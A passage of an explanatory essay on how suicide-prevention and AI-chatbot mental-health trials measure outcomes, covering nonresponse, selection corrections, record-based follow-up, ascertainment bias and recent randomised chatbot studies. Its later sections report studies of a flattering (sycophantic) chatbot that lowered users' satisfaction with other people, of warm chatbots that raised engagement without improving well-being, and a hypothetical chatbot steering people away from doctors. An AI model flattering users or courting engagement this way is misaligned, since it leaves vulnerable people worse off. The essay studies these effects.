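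This is correct only if, within each group, people who answered did as well on average as those who did not. If 90% of the high-intent users who did not answer had suicidal thoughts, the true rate would be 52%. Weighting works best with information that predicts both who answers and how they are doing, so intent at the end of the conversation is a good candidate. Weighting also requires that everyone have some chance of answering. If researchers never interviewed any callers who needed an ambulance, weighting cannot correct for their absence.

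The economist James Heckman developed a correction for cases in which people's reasons for not answering are related to the outcome in ways that the records do not show. In a simple version, for an outcome measured as a score:

Average among people who answer = μ + c × λ(p)

Here μ is the average score for everyone, p is the share who answer, and c measures how strongly willingness to answer is related to the score. The value of λ(p), which comes from the bell curve, is zero if everyone answers, 0.80 if half do and 1.16 if 30% do.

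To use this, researchers need something that changes who answers but has no other connection with the outcome. A company could randomly offer users either $10 or $50 to complete a distress questionnaire. Suppose 30% of those offered $10 answer, with an average distress of 4.0 out of 10, and 50% of those offered $50 answer, with an average of 4.6. The larger payment has apparently brought in people who are more distressed. Putting both results into the formula gives:

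4.0 = μ + 1.16c

4.6 = μ + 0.80c

The solution is c = −1.7 and μ = 5.9. The estimated average is well above either group's answers because it includes the people who did not answer even for $50, who are assumed to be even more distressed, with an average above 7. That assumption comes from the bell curve, since none of them answered. If the hidden factors follow some other distribution, the estimate could be badly wrong. The payment must also not affect how distressed people feel or how they describe their distress.

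A more direct solution is to pick some of the missing people at random and try very hard to find them. Suppose Gould's team had picked 100 of the 705 callers missing from the earlier study, reached 90, and found that 54 of them had had suicidal thoughts. The rate among the 100 would be between 54% and 64%, depending on the ten still missing. Combining this sample with the original interviews would narrow the range for all 1,085 callers from 15–80% to 50–57%, plus or minus about six percentage points for chance.

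This method works even if the missing people differ from those who answered. However, researchers must randomly choose whom to pursue and find nearly all of them, and the extra effort must not change what people say. Researchers also cannot ethically keep pursuing someone who has refused. In the 2025 study, they could have used this method for the 141 callers who had agreed to an interview but could not be reached. They would still have needed bounds or assumptions for the people who refused.

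A chatbot company would usually learn more by getting answers from 240 of 300 randomly chosen users than by emailing 300,000 and hearing from 6,000. If everyone who didn't answer would have said the conversation helped, the share of users helped would be much higher than if none of them would have. The gap between those two results would be 20 percentage points in the smaller study, before allowing for chance, and 98 points in the larger one.

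### When the interview helps

An interviewer who learns that someone is planning suicide has to act on it. In the 2025 study, interviewers reconnected callers with the crisis centre if they had current suicide plans or serious intent to die, or had harmed themselves and not received treatment. Hepburn reports in *Dr. Madelyn Gould on How Automation Creates a Crisis-Intervention Feedback Loop* that Gould hires only people who have worked on a crisis line or have equivalent experience. The Beijing hotline's counsellors went further and gave callers who were still at high risk more psychological support, including a safety plan.

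Such interviews may change the outcome they are meant to measure, more likely because follow-up contact helps people than because the questions harm them. There is little reason to fear that asking about suicide plants the idea. Joiner and colleagues cite a study in which young people, including those already at risk, became neither more distressed nor more suicidal after answering such questions.

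How much follow-up calls help is uncertain. In *Effect of telephone follow-up on repeated suicide attempt*, patients discharged from an emergency psychiatry department who completed all three follow-up calls had a 59% lower risk of another attempt than the control group, after adjustment. But people who answer all three calls may have been doing better anyway. The same paper describes a French study that found no benefit when it counted everyone assigned to receive a call. Repeat attempts were halved only when the analysis was limited to people who had followed the study's procedure.

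Many crisis centres thought follow-up useful enough to make it part of their own service. Hepburn describes how they took up the researchers' practice of asking permission for a later call. Gould, Lake and colleagues then evaluated these calls as a form of care in *Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*, using data from 550 callers.

Interviews can reduce the measured difference between two chatbots if interviewers help the people they find at risk. Suppose that after two weeks, 30 of every 1,000 users of version A are on course to attempt suicide in the following months, compared with 15 of every 1,000 users of version B. If interviewers find these people and prevent two-thirds of the attempts, there will be ten attempts per 1,000 users with version A and five with version B. The rate is still twice as high with version A, but the difference has shrunk from 15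 to five per 1,000, so a trial would need about three times as many people to detect it. Answers from the first interview are less affected because people give them before the interviewer can help, although expecting a call may make someone feel less alone.

Researchers can measure the effect of the interviews by randomly choosing who receives them, then checking medical and death records for everyone. They cannot ethically avoid the problem by asking about suicide and ignoring the answers. Anyone who sends automated questionnaires, which Gould told Hepburn would be a cheap way for crisis lines to get feedback, has the same responsibility if the questions cover current suicidal thoughts. A chatbot company that sends such a questionnaire at two in the morning needs someone available to respond at that hour.

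## How suicide-prevention trials find out what happened

Medical and death records cover people who never answer a questionnaire, and random assignment gives researchers a fair comparison. Crisis-line studies have rarely used both.

Hoffberg and colleagues found 33 studies of the effects of crisis lines, published between 1990 and May 2018. About half measured results only during the contact or at its end, and only two were randomised trials. The reviewers judged 80% of the studies at high risk of bias and just one at low risk.

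One study matched older users of a Hong Kong helpline with suicides in the records of the Coroner's Court. The suicide rate was 86.3 per 100,000 among men who used the helpline, compared with 32.6 among older men in general. For women, the rates were 42.8 and 16.7. People who live alone or have a mental illness are probably more likely both to use a helpline and to die by suicide, so the rates could be higher among users even if the helpline did no harm. The researchers knew almost every user's outcome, but they couldn't know how many of the same users would have died without the helpline.

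One of the two randomised trials tested programmes for the relatives and friends of suicidal men who would not seek help themselves. The relatives and friends reported that the men attempted suicide less often afterwards. But all of them had received one of the programmes, so the men might have improved without one. Hoffberg and colleagues also noticed inconsistent participant numbers and unexplained dropouts.

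*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 studies of easily accessible help for suicidal adults, 16 of them about telephone or text-based support. It calls the evidence for crisis lines robust, although it acknowledges that most of the studies were observational and measured short-term effects. "Robust" is too strong, because distress tends to fall after people seek help, whether or not the help works. In one of the few randomised trials in the review, all 421 men received screening and information about services, and researchers also directed one group to a website about depression and suicide. Suicidal ideation fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

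### Training some counsellors sooner than others

The other randomised trial in Hoffberg's review tested whether Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training, a course for crisis-line counsellors, helped callers. Gould's team could not ethically turn some callers away, so they randomised when 17 American crisis centres received the training. Every centre was due to get it in one of three periods, and callers could reach a counsellor throughout.

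*Impact of applied suicide intervention skills training* (2013) describes what monitors heard on 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal people. According to LivingWorks (2023), which sells the course, the monitors did not know how each counsellor had been trained, and the counsellors did not know they were being monitored. That is an advantage over studies in which counsellors may have tried harder because they knew someone was listening. But a monitor who knew the course could probably have guessed from the way counsellors talked which of them had taken it.

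Callers to trained counsellors were more likely to seem less suicidal by the end of the call than callers to other counsellors (odds ratio 1.74, confidence interval 1.39 to 2.18). If 40% of callers to other counsellors seemed less suicidal, that ratio would correspond to about 54% of callers to trained ones. Callers to trained counsellors were also more likely to seem less depressed, less overwhelmed and more hopeful, but by smaller margins.

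It is less clear which part of the course helped. SPRC's *ASIST’s Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014) reports that trained counsellors did not assess suicide risk more thoroughly or show more empathy. They did keep callers on the line longer, and they talked more about reasons for living, mixed feelings about dying, and friends or relatives who could help. The trial does not establish that these distinctive features of the course are effective, although LivingWorks concludes that this has been proven. The trial randomised when each centre received the course, not which callers discussed their reasons for living, and someone who is already calming down may find that subject easier to talk about.

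Monitoring ended with the call, so the trial provides good evidence that training can improve a de-escalation rating, but none about whether callers were safer the following week. LivingWorks objects that requiring proof of lower suicide rates almost always means nothing is done. That is a fair objection to demanding a trial large enough to count deaths, but it doesn't justify skipping a telephone call two weeks later or a search of hospital records for callers who agree to one.

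### Assigning people before asking them

The trial among outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts went straight to the records. Simon, Beck and colleagues (2016), in *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, set out the procedure:

1. Every week, software searched the records of American health systems for adult outpatients who had reported thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half of recent days.
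2. The software immediately assigned each of them at random to usual care, an offer of care management, or an offer of online skills training.
3. Staff invited people in the two offer groups by secure message, up to three times. Anyone could refuse. Staff never contacted the usual-care group.
4. For the next 18 months, the researchers looked for self-harm in medical records, insurance claims and state death records.
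5. They compared everyone according to their original group, including people who had refused the offer or ignored it.

Care managers regularly assessed people's suicide risk and encouraged them to keep up suitable treatment. The skills programme used videos to teach four techniques, including paced breathing, from dialectical behaviour therapy, an established treatment for people who repeatedly harm themselves. A coach sent messages to encourage practice. Both programmes supplemented people's ordinary care.

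Assigning people before asking for their consent is called a Zelen design, after the statistician Marvin Zelen. In an ordinary trial, only volunteers enter, and those in the control group know what they have missed. Here, the researchers could study people who would never have volunteered, and nobody in the control group could be disappointed. The drawback is that people in usual care did not know they were in a study. Hatcher, Sharon and colleagues used a variant in *The ACCESS study*, which involved people who had come to hospital after self-harm. They asked the control group to complete questionnaires and interviews, but did not offer them the intervention. This lets researchers measure mood, which hospital records seldom contain, but it brings back the problem of people who don't answer.

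The outpatient trial assigned 18,882 people and analysed 18,644:

| | Usual care | Care management | Skills training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 6,187 | 6,230 | 6,227 |
| People who harmed themselves | 162 | 172 | 206 |
| Estimated rate over 18 months | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Hazard ratio, any self-harm | – | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |
| Hazard ratio, hospital admission or death | – | 1.03 (0.71 to 1.51) | 1.34 (0.94 to 1.91) |
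| Hazard ratio, including unconfirmed events | – | 1.10 (0.92 to 1.33) | 1.17 (0.97 to 1.41) |
| Ever took part | – | 31% | 39% |
| Took part beyond nine months | – | 17% | 2% |

The intervals are 97.5%, slightly wider than the usual 95%, because the researchers compared two programmes with usual care and so had two chances of a false positive.

Trials that use records still have some missing data. About 28% of each group had less than 18 months of follow-up, because a person's data ended when they left their health plan or died of another cause. The estimated rates are higher than the simple shares (162 of 6,187 is 2.6%), presumably because they account for the shorter follow-up. Still, the losses were nearly equal in the three groups and did not depend on whether people were willing to answer a researcher.

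### Why skills training might have raised self-harm

Care management made no clear difference, and people offered skills training harmed themselves more often. This increase was unexpected and has several possible explanations.

Chance is one possible explanation for the apparent harm from skills training, because the lower end of its confidence interval is close to 1. Significant results also tend to be exaggerated when a trial is too small to detect modest effects reliably. Gratzer's *From the Editor* quotes an editorial arguing that this trial probably was too small, since most people with suicidal thoughts never harm themselves. The researchers had planned for 3.75% to do so, but the rate in usual care was 3.1%. The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from care management, because the interval for that treatment includes a reduction of up to 16%. A shortage of events is a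 weaker explanation for the apparent harm from skills training, although the true increase may well be smaller than 29%.

Low uptake makes the result more puzzling. If the offer had no effect on people who never used the programme, the extra 0.8 percentage points of self-harm all occurred among the 39% who did. That would be about two extra people per 100 users, which is a large effect for four online lessons. The invitations might have upset people who never replied, but the care management group received similar invitations without a clear rise in self-harm.

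The researchers suggested that brief contact with a limited programme had discouraged some patients, according to The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*. In both groups, people who took part for less than three months had the highest risk, and those who actively declined had the lowest. Figures in *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation* (Simon and Shortreed, 2021) fit this explanation. About 26% of the skills group started and gave up within three months, compared with 5% of the care management group, so if a brief, disappointing attempt is harmful, far more people in the skills group were exposed to that harm.

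That pattern is suggestive at best, because people were not randomly assigned to stop early. People who were getting worse may have stopped logging in. Someone who harmed themselves in the second month and then stopped would also count as a brief participant, even though the self-harm came first. The most reliable comparison is still between the whole groups, which shows that more self-harm followed the offer but not why.

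The programme apparently did not replace professional treatment, since the groups used other mental health services about equally. Health records would not show whether people confided less in their friends.

*SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory, 2022) reports Dr Simon's view that staff need to find out at once how a patient is receiving their messages, and should stop contacting anyone who finds them unhelpful. Psychiatric News (2022) quotes him and his colleagues as rejecting only the low-intensity interventions they had tested. They did not conclude that health systems should stop looking for people at risk.

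Simon and Shortreed also ask whether they skipped a step. Earlier trials gave intensive therapy to a few hundred motivated volunteers, while theirs gave a light version, as online lessons, to thousands of people who had not asked for it. This changed both the treatment and the patients at once. A chatbot that suggests breathing exercises to anyone who mentions suicide is more like the online lessons than the intensive therapy they were adapted from.

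Low uptake also complicated the trial's safety checks. An ethics board had ruled that interim checks could not use outcomes for anyone who had actively refused a programme. People in usual care had no offer to refuse, so the rule removed people only from the two offer groups. The people it removed turned out to be those at lowest risk.

Suppose 20% of the people offered an intervention refuse it and have a 1% risk of self-harm, while the other 80% have a 3.5% risk. The whole group's risk is 3%, the same as in usual care. If the analysis leaves out the refusers, the risk appears to be 3.5%, and a harmless offer looks dangerous. The last interim check, in 2019, left out refusers and produced a warning signal. When programmers added them back, the signal fell below the threshold and the trial continued. The final analysis also included everyone and still found more self-harm with skills training,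 so the warning may not have been entirely false. Any chatbot trial that analyses only the people who kept chatting would have the same kind of bias, but its direction would depend on who left.

### Letters after a crisis call

The psychiatrist Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom studied 843 people in San Francisco who had been in hospital because they were depressed or suicidal and had then refused further treatment. About half received short, friendly letters at least four times a year for five years, and the rest received none. Suicide was less common in the group that received letters, significantly so in the first two years, but the difference later faded.

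Later results are mixed. A meta-analysis cited by Reger and colleagues found fewer suicide attempts one year after people began receiving such messages, but not after two years. Results can also depend on which outcome researchers choose. In *Efficacy of a short message service brief contact intervention* (2023), people treated in hospital for self-harm received either supportive text messages or usual treatment. Over 24 months, the text-message group had 22% fewer repeat episodes, but the time to the first repeat did not differ between the groups.

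Both results can be true. Suppose 20 of every 100 people in each group harm themselves again, an average of twice each without the messages and 1.5 times with them. The messages would prevent 10 of 40 episodes without changing how many people harm themselves again. The outpatient trial counted only each person's first episode, so it could not have detected such a benefit.

The American crisis line for veterans adopted the idea on a much larger scale. Over a year, callers received nine cards with caring messages and details of where to find help. Reger and colleagues randomised only who signed the cards, a clinician or a fellow veteran. Among 94,310 veterans, 7.6% of those who received a clinician's cards attempted suicide within a year, compared with 7.4% of those who received a veteran's. The signature evidently made little difference, which is unsurprising because many veterans researchers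 interviewed could not remember who had sent the cards. Because both groups received cards, the similar rates do not show whether the cards prevented any attempts.

The researchers compared callers in the programme with callers from before it and found almost equal rates of attempts (7.7% with letters and 7.8% without). The adjusted hazard ratio was 1.02 (confidence interval 0.95 to 1.09). If the two groups were otherwise comparable, any reduction in recorded attempts was probably no more than about 5%.

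But the groups differed because the pandemic began shortly before the programme. Recipients were less likely than earlier callers to have had outpatient mental health care in the year before the call (58.5% compared with 64.9%). They were also less likely to have it in the year after the call (70.9% compared with 75.1%), but after adjustment for the earlier difference and others, their rate of using such care was 19% higher.

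The adjusted figure is probably closer to the truth, since recipients started further behind and partly caught up, narrowing the gap from 6.4 percentage points to 4.2. But recipients might have caught up without the letters as clinics recovered from the first months of the pandemic. The researchers had planned to use difference-in-differences, which compares the changes in the two groups and assumes that both would have changed equally without the letters. They abandoned that plan because the data did not support the assumption.

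This result and Motto's may be compatible, because the messages in earlier trials came from someone the patients knew, while the veterans had never met the people who signed their cards.

### More care, more recorded attempts

Another reason the letters could have worked without appearing to is that researchers counted only the suicide attempts that somebody recorded. If an intervention brings people into care, doctors will learn about more of their attempts. This is called ascertainment bias.

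Let a be the true share of people who attempt suicide, and c the share of those people whose attempts reach the records. The recorded rate is a × c, so when researchers compare an intervention (1) with no intervention (0), they observe:

recorded ratio = (a₁ / a₀) × (c₁ / c₀)

Suppose an intervention reduces suicide attempts from 10% to 8% but raises the share of attempts that are recorded from 60% to 75%. The recorded rate is then 6% in both groups, so the records don't show the 20% reduction in attempts.

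The veterans' figures could hide a smaller benefit in the same way. If the records captured 70% of attempts among people without letters and 75% among people with them, the true rates would be 11.1% and 10.3%, a reduction of about 8%. Nobody knows what shares the records actually captured. Reger and colleagues acknowledge that attempts may have come to light more often among recipients. The veterans' health system tracks suicide attempts itself, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

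The bias can also conceal harm. A chatbot that persuaded people to avoid doctors would reduce recorded attempts even if actual attempts were rising. That error is more dangerous, because the company would take the drop as evidence of success.

In the outpatient trial, ascertainment bias could in principle explain the whole increase in the skills group. The share of self-harm that reached the records would have had to be 29% higher than in usual care, for example 77% instead of 60%. Simon and Shortreed had planned two checks for this. In the first, they counted only self-harm that led to hospital admission or death, since people have less choice about seeking care after a severe injury. If better recording explained the whole increase, the hazard ratio for these events should have fallen towards 1, but it was 1.34. In the second, they also counted possible self-harm that the clinical notes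 did not confirm, in case the programme had made patients more willing to tell a doctor what they had done. That reduced the ratio to 1.17.

Ascertainment bias is unlikely to explain the whole increase, given these checks and the similar use of other services in the three groups. Neither check is decisive, because there were few severe events and the broader count may have included accidents, which would pull the ratio towards 1 even if the harm were real.

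Simon and Shortreed reject surveying everyone in the trial about self-harm. People who had given up on the programme would probably be less likely to reply. A survey would also mean contacting the usual-care group, who until then had heard nothing from the researchers and might benefit from the contact.

Death records depend much less on whether someone has sought care. Reger and colleagues found no clear difference in deaths from all causes (hazard ratio 1.07, confidence interval 0.96 to 1.18), but most of those deaths probably had nothing to do with suicide. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) describes an evaluation of another outreach programme for veterans, which found fewer non-fatal attempts but no association with suicide deaths. Outreach usually brings more attempts into the records, so better recording is unlikely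 to explain the fall in attempts.

### Randomising without withholding help

Few researchers would assign a suicidal person to receive no help. They can instead use one of several trial designs that give everyone some form of support, though each design suits a different question.

Comparing two active versions, as in the trial of signatures, estimates how much better one is than the other. This can be a demanding test. In a trial reviewed by King, Harness and colleagues (2025) in *Suicide Prevention in Youth*, researchers assigned 565 adolescents who had recently harmed themselves to a 30-minute online session of therapeutic exercises or to a supportive programme of the same length. Immediately afterwards, those who did the exercises reported less self-hatred and a stronger desire to stop harming themselves. Three months later, the groups did not differ in how often they harmed themselves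 or in suicidal ideation, so the early results alone would have made the exercises look successful.

Researchers can also give everyone basic help and randomise who gets something more. *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention* is a protocol for a trial of supportive text messages among 510 veterans and service members, all of whom get access to resources for getting help. The trial can estimate what the messages add to those resources, but not what they would do for somebody with no other support.

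A staggered start, as in Gould's trial, suits a service that plans to introduce a change everywhere. In this invented example, two groups of crisis centres receive training at different times, and the figures are the share of callers who are less suicidal at the end of the call:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres trained before period 2 | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Centres trained before period 3 | 40% | 45% | 60% |

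The early centres improved by 15 percentage points after their training. But the late centres improved by five points over the same time without training, perhaps because all centres had hired more staff. The estimated effect of training is the difference, ten points. By period 3 all the centres had been trained, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

When the same people wait for help and then receive it, researchers are limited in what they can learn about later outcomes. If half of a group of patients start therapy in January and the rest in April, comparing the two halves cannot show what therapy does after a year. Crisis lines differ because most callers in period 2 will not call again. Researchers could search the records for those callers a year later and compare people who happened to reach a trained centre with people who reached an untrained one. A chatbot company that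 introduced a new model region by region could do the same if it chose the order at random and few users came back after the change.

With randomised encouragement, everyone can use the service and chance decides only who receives an extra prompt to do so. Inviting a random selection of ChatGPT users to name a trusted contact would be an example. If the prompt affects people only by getting them to use the service, and puts nobody off, the effect on those it persuades is:

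(outcome with prompt − outcome without) / (use with prompt − use without)

Suppose a chatbot's prompt raises the share of people who contact a helpline from 20% to 30%, and the share who have a crisis in the next month falls from 15% to 14%. Dividing the 1-point fall by the 10-point rise gives 0.10, so contacting the helpline reduced the risk of a crisis by ten percentage points among people who contacted it because of the prompt. The estimate does not apply to people who would have contacted it anyway, or to those who would not do so even with the prompt. It also requires a very large trial, since nine people in ten behave the same with or without the prompt.

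The design fails if the prompt doesn't get more people to use the service. In a Dutch trial in Spahn's review, 772 people with severe suicidal thoughts and little motivation to call a helpline had completed a self-test on a suicide-prevention website. Some received a short message that addressed their reasons for not seeking help, and the others received a standard one. Those who got the tailored message said they were more likely to contact the helpline later, but 33.1% of them used the link to it, compared with 35.7% of the others. Without an increase in use, researchers could not have estimated the helpline's effect, even with careful follow-up.

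## Trials of AI conversations that checked on people later

Chatbot researchers can randomise people more easily than crisis lines can, because most of their volunteers are in no danger and come to no obvious harm from a worse chatbot or none. In several recent trials, researchers assigned hundreds or thousands of people to AI conversations and asked them weeks later how they were doing. Some also asked people how they felt straight after each chat, so they can check whether replies that make people feel better at the time also leave them better off weeks later.

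### Mood after a chat and well-being after a month

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), researchers paid 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the chatbot warmer or colder in five steps by adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and confided in the user, while the cold versions were formal and distant. The researchers also randomly assigned whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier chats.

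Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 (91.2%) finished the month, and dropout did not differ between groups. That completion rate is unusually high. When Zhang and colleagues followed up with their Character.AI users after a year, only 37% answered.

People who discussed personal matters rated their mood before and after every chat. The warm versions left them about 2.5 points happier out of 100 than the cold versions did (confidence interval 1.4 to 3.7). But mood after warm chats fell by 0.12 points per session, compared with 0.04 after cold ones. At those rates, the advantage would have shrunk from about 3.3 points in the first session to 1.8 in the last.

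At the end of the month, everyone completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Average scores for the warm and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (−0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

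The mood gain was small, at 2.5 points, so the trial doesn't rule out that a larger gain would improve well-being. It does show that a company could have chosen the warm version for its effect on mood without measurably improving its users' well-being. The trial compared only two kinds of AI, so it doesn't show whether either was better than no AI.

The trial collected several other measures that companies use as proxies. The first four rows of this table are in points out of 100:

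| | Warm AI compared with cold AI | Personal topics compared with political ones |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 5.4 higher | 2.1 higher |
| Engaging | 7.4 higher | No clear difference |
| Helpful | No clear difference | 4.3 lower |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 higher | 7.5 higher |
| Emotional health after a month | No difference | 0.06 standard deviations lower |

Helpfulness ratings did better here than the other proxies. They matched emotional health in both comparisons, showing no difference in one and a decline in the other. Liking the chatbot and wanting more of it were misleading both times. Two comparisons are not enough to validate a proxy, and "helpful" may mean something different in a chat about housing policy than in one about a divorce. But because Kirk and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, the last two rows show, as studies of return visits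 could not, that their warm AI made people want to come back without making them any better off.

The result for personal topics is odd. People who spent a month discussing their own problems ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who spent it arguing about policy. To find out whether this was harm, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 other people from the same pool who had talked to the AI once and then had no contact with it for a month (86.5% of them answered the later survey). Emotional health was 0.09 standard deviations higher in the political group than among these people, and about the same in the personal group. (The paper's interval for the first figure, 0.08 to 0.25, is so lopsided that it may contain a misprint.)

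Kirk and colleagues conclude that the personal chats did not directly harm people but may have kept them from benefiting from another activity. That conclusion is tentative because the study did not randomly assign people to have one chat or twenty. People who have talked about their problems for a month may also notice those problems more when they fill in a questionnaire.

The final questionnaires came in the same session as the last chat, so they measured the effect of a month's use but not how much of it lasted after people stopped. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers followed up with participants later. The trial, for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, involved a representative British sample of 2,302 people. Of those who discussed a personal matter such as their health with GPT-4o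 for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice. The follow-up came after two weeks, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, which also reports that 60% followed the advice even when the problem was severe and the stakes were high.

Well-being improved no more among people who got advice from GPT-4o than among people who only had a casual conversation. A company that counted followed advice as success would still have reported a 75% success rate. Some people were probably already inclined to do what GPT-4o suggested. Good advice can also be too minor to affect a general well-being score.

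### Trials that found a benefit

The largest reported benefit comes from a trial of students in Israel. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, published in April 2026, describes the trial, which randomly assigned them to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy, or a waiting list, with a follow-up three months later. The trial had 995 participants, 336 of them in the Kai group, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*. At 12 weeks, anxiety was 2.15 points lower with Kai than on the waiting list (1.65 to 2.65) and 2.17 points lower than with group therapy (1.67 to 2.67), according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. Depression was similar with Kai and group therapy.

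The anxiety figures for group therapy and the waiting list are almost identical, so Kai beat a treatment that had apparently not worked for anxiety. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* also compares an AI platform with group therapy and a waiting list among young adults. Among people who started with clinical levels of anxiety, 56.5% of those using the AI had dropped below the cut-off by the end, compared with 10.4% of those in group therapy. The AI's lead over group therapy on anxiety, well-being and life satisfaction lasted until the follow-up.

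The 10.4% is surprisingly low, because regression to the mean should have brought more than one in ten below the cut-off even without treatment. Perhaps the sessions were poor, or students skipped them. The trial's entry in the ISRCTN public registry, *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion compared to traditional therapeutic approaches*, also lists a second experiment comparing Kai with individual therapy, which should be a harder test.

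Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested an app called Flourish, whose chatbot suggests exercises such as writing in a journal or complimenting someone. They gave the app to about half of 486 students at three American colleges and put the rest on a waiting list. After six weeks, the app group scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive feelings such as calm. It also reported somewhat more belonging and resilience, and less loneliness. Negative feelings, depression, anxiety and stress did not change detectably.

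The researchers point out that the students were not clinically ill and used the app lightly, which may explain the lack of change in symptoms. But the positive results are fragile. The main analysis tested whether the two groups changed differently over time on eight measures of well-being. The smallest p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance, was 0.020. A strict correction for testing eight outcomes would require a p-value below about 0.006, so none of the eight would pass, though the simple comparison of positive feelings at week six, with a p-value of 0.002, would. Two of the authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it. The students were also still using the app when they answered, so the trial did not measure whether any benefit lasted after they stopped.

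The 2025 trial of Therabot, another generative chatbot for mental health, has that last problem too. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants had four weeks of daily use and then four weeks of use on demand. They could therefore still have been using Therabot when they filled in a questionnaire at eight weeks.

### Waiting lists and self-report

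Some people on a waiting list may be disappointed, and others may put off looking for help because they expect to get the app soon. Either would make the app look better than it is. People who are given the app know it is supposed to make them feel better, and this may affect how they fill in the questionnaire.

Even a small bias can matter. Suppose scores on a 27-point depression questionnaire have a standard deviation of 5. If people who got the chatbot rate their depression one point lower out of gratitude or optimism, the trial will show a benefit of 0.20 standard deviations even if the chatbot does nothing.

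*Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which pooled 32 randomised trials with 6,089 participants, found an effect of the same size on depression when the control group had an active alternative. Against a waiting list or no treatment, the effect was 0.48. However, *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did not find a smaller effect on depression against active controls. It covered 29 trials of chatbots that teach cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The effect was 0.60 against active controls and 0.49 against passive ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For anxiety, both reviews found smaller effects against active controls. Comparisons with waiting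 lists probably exaggerate some results, but they can't explain all of them.

Two smaller trials used more demanding comparisons. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT, or questionnaires alone, and found no significant differences in depression or anxiety. But with about 62 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least half a standard deviation, larger than most of the effects in either review.

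*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* studied people in London who were waiting for therapy from the National Health Service. The researchers screened 2,161 patients and randomised 76, assigning two-thirds to the chatbot Wysa, but lost touch with 30. Over 12 weeks, average depression scores changed by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. The trial was too small and lost too many people to show that Wysa has no effect, but it is the only one of the recent trials with participants who had already been referred to a health service for treatment, either by a doctor or by themselves.

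### What happens to other relationships

A questionnaire about mood can miss changes in how people get on with friends and family, the harm Sophie Rottenberg's mother suspected. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes among 1,364 Americans. Every other day for three weeks, participants discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot.

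People who used the flattering version felt better after their chats than people who used the neutral one, and rated the chats as more helpful. But they were later less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They did not spend less time with others.

The researchers think the flattering chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People felt better understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points with the neutral version but only 0.13 points with the flattering one. This smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but only the chatbot was randomly assigned, not how well understood people felt, so something else could have caused both the smaller gap and the drop in satisfaction.

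The drop is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs to be confirmed in another trial. The difference is also between two chatbots, so it doesn't show that people with the flattering version were less satisfied than they would have been with no chatbot.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied whether talking to an AI changes whom people want to talk to next. In a 28-day trial conducted with OpenAI, participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. In the personal group, the share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3% (people could choose both). Neither share changed much in the impersonal group.

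Attrition is a serious problem in Shi and colleagues' trial, which enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981 (39%). The rest dropped out, skipped too many daily chats or surveys, or failed other checks. Among those who remained, 31.6% of the personal group had favoured AI at the start, compared with 20.2% of the impersonal group. If the groups were about the same size, chance would produce a gap that wide in fewer than one trial in a hundred. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have quit when they had to do it every day and stayed when they could talk about something else. The researchers adjusted for initial preference, but those who stayed may have differed in other ways too.

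The trial measured what people said they preferred, and this paper does not report whether they were better off. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) does not report this either. It describes a five-day Google DeepMind trial of relationship advice that measured closeness, reliance and how much people disclosed. The trial removed anyone who missed a day, so its 992 participants had 4,960 conversations. Its data therefore exclude anyone who found the chats upsetting enough to stop.

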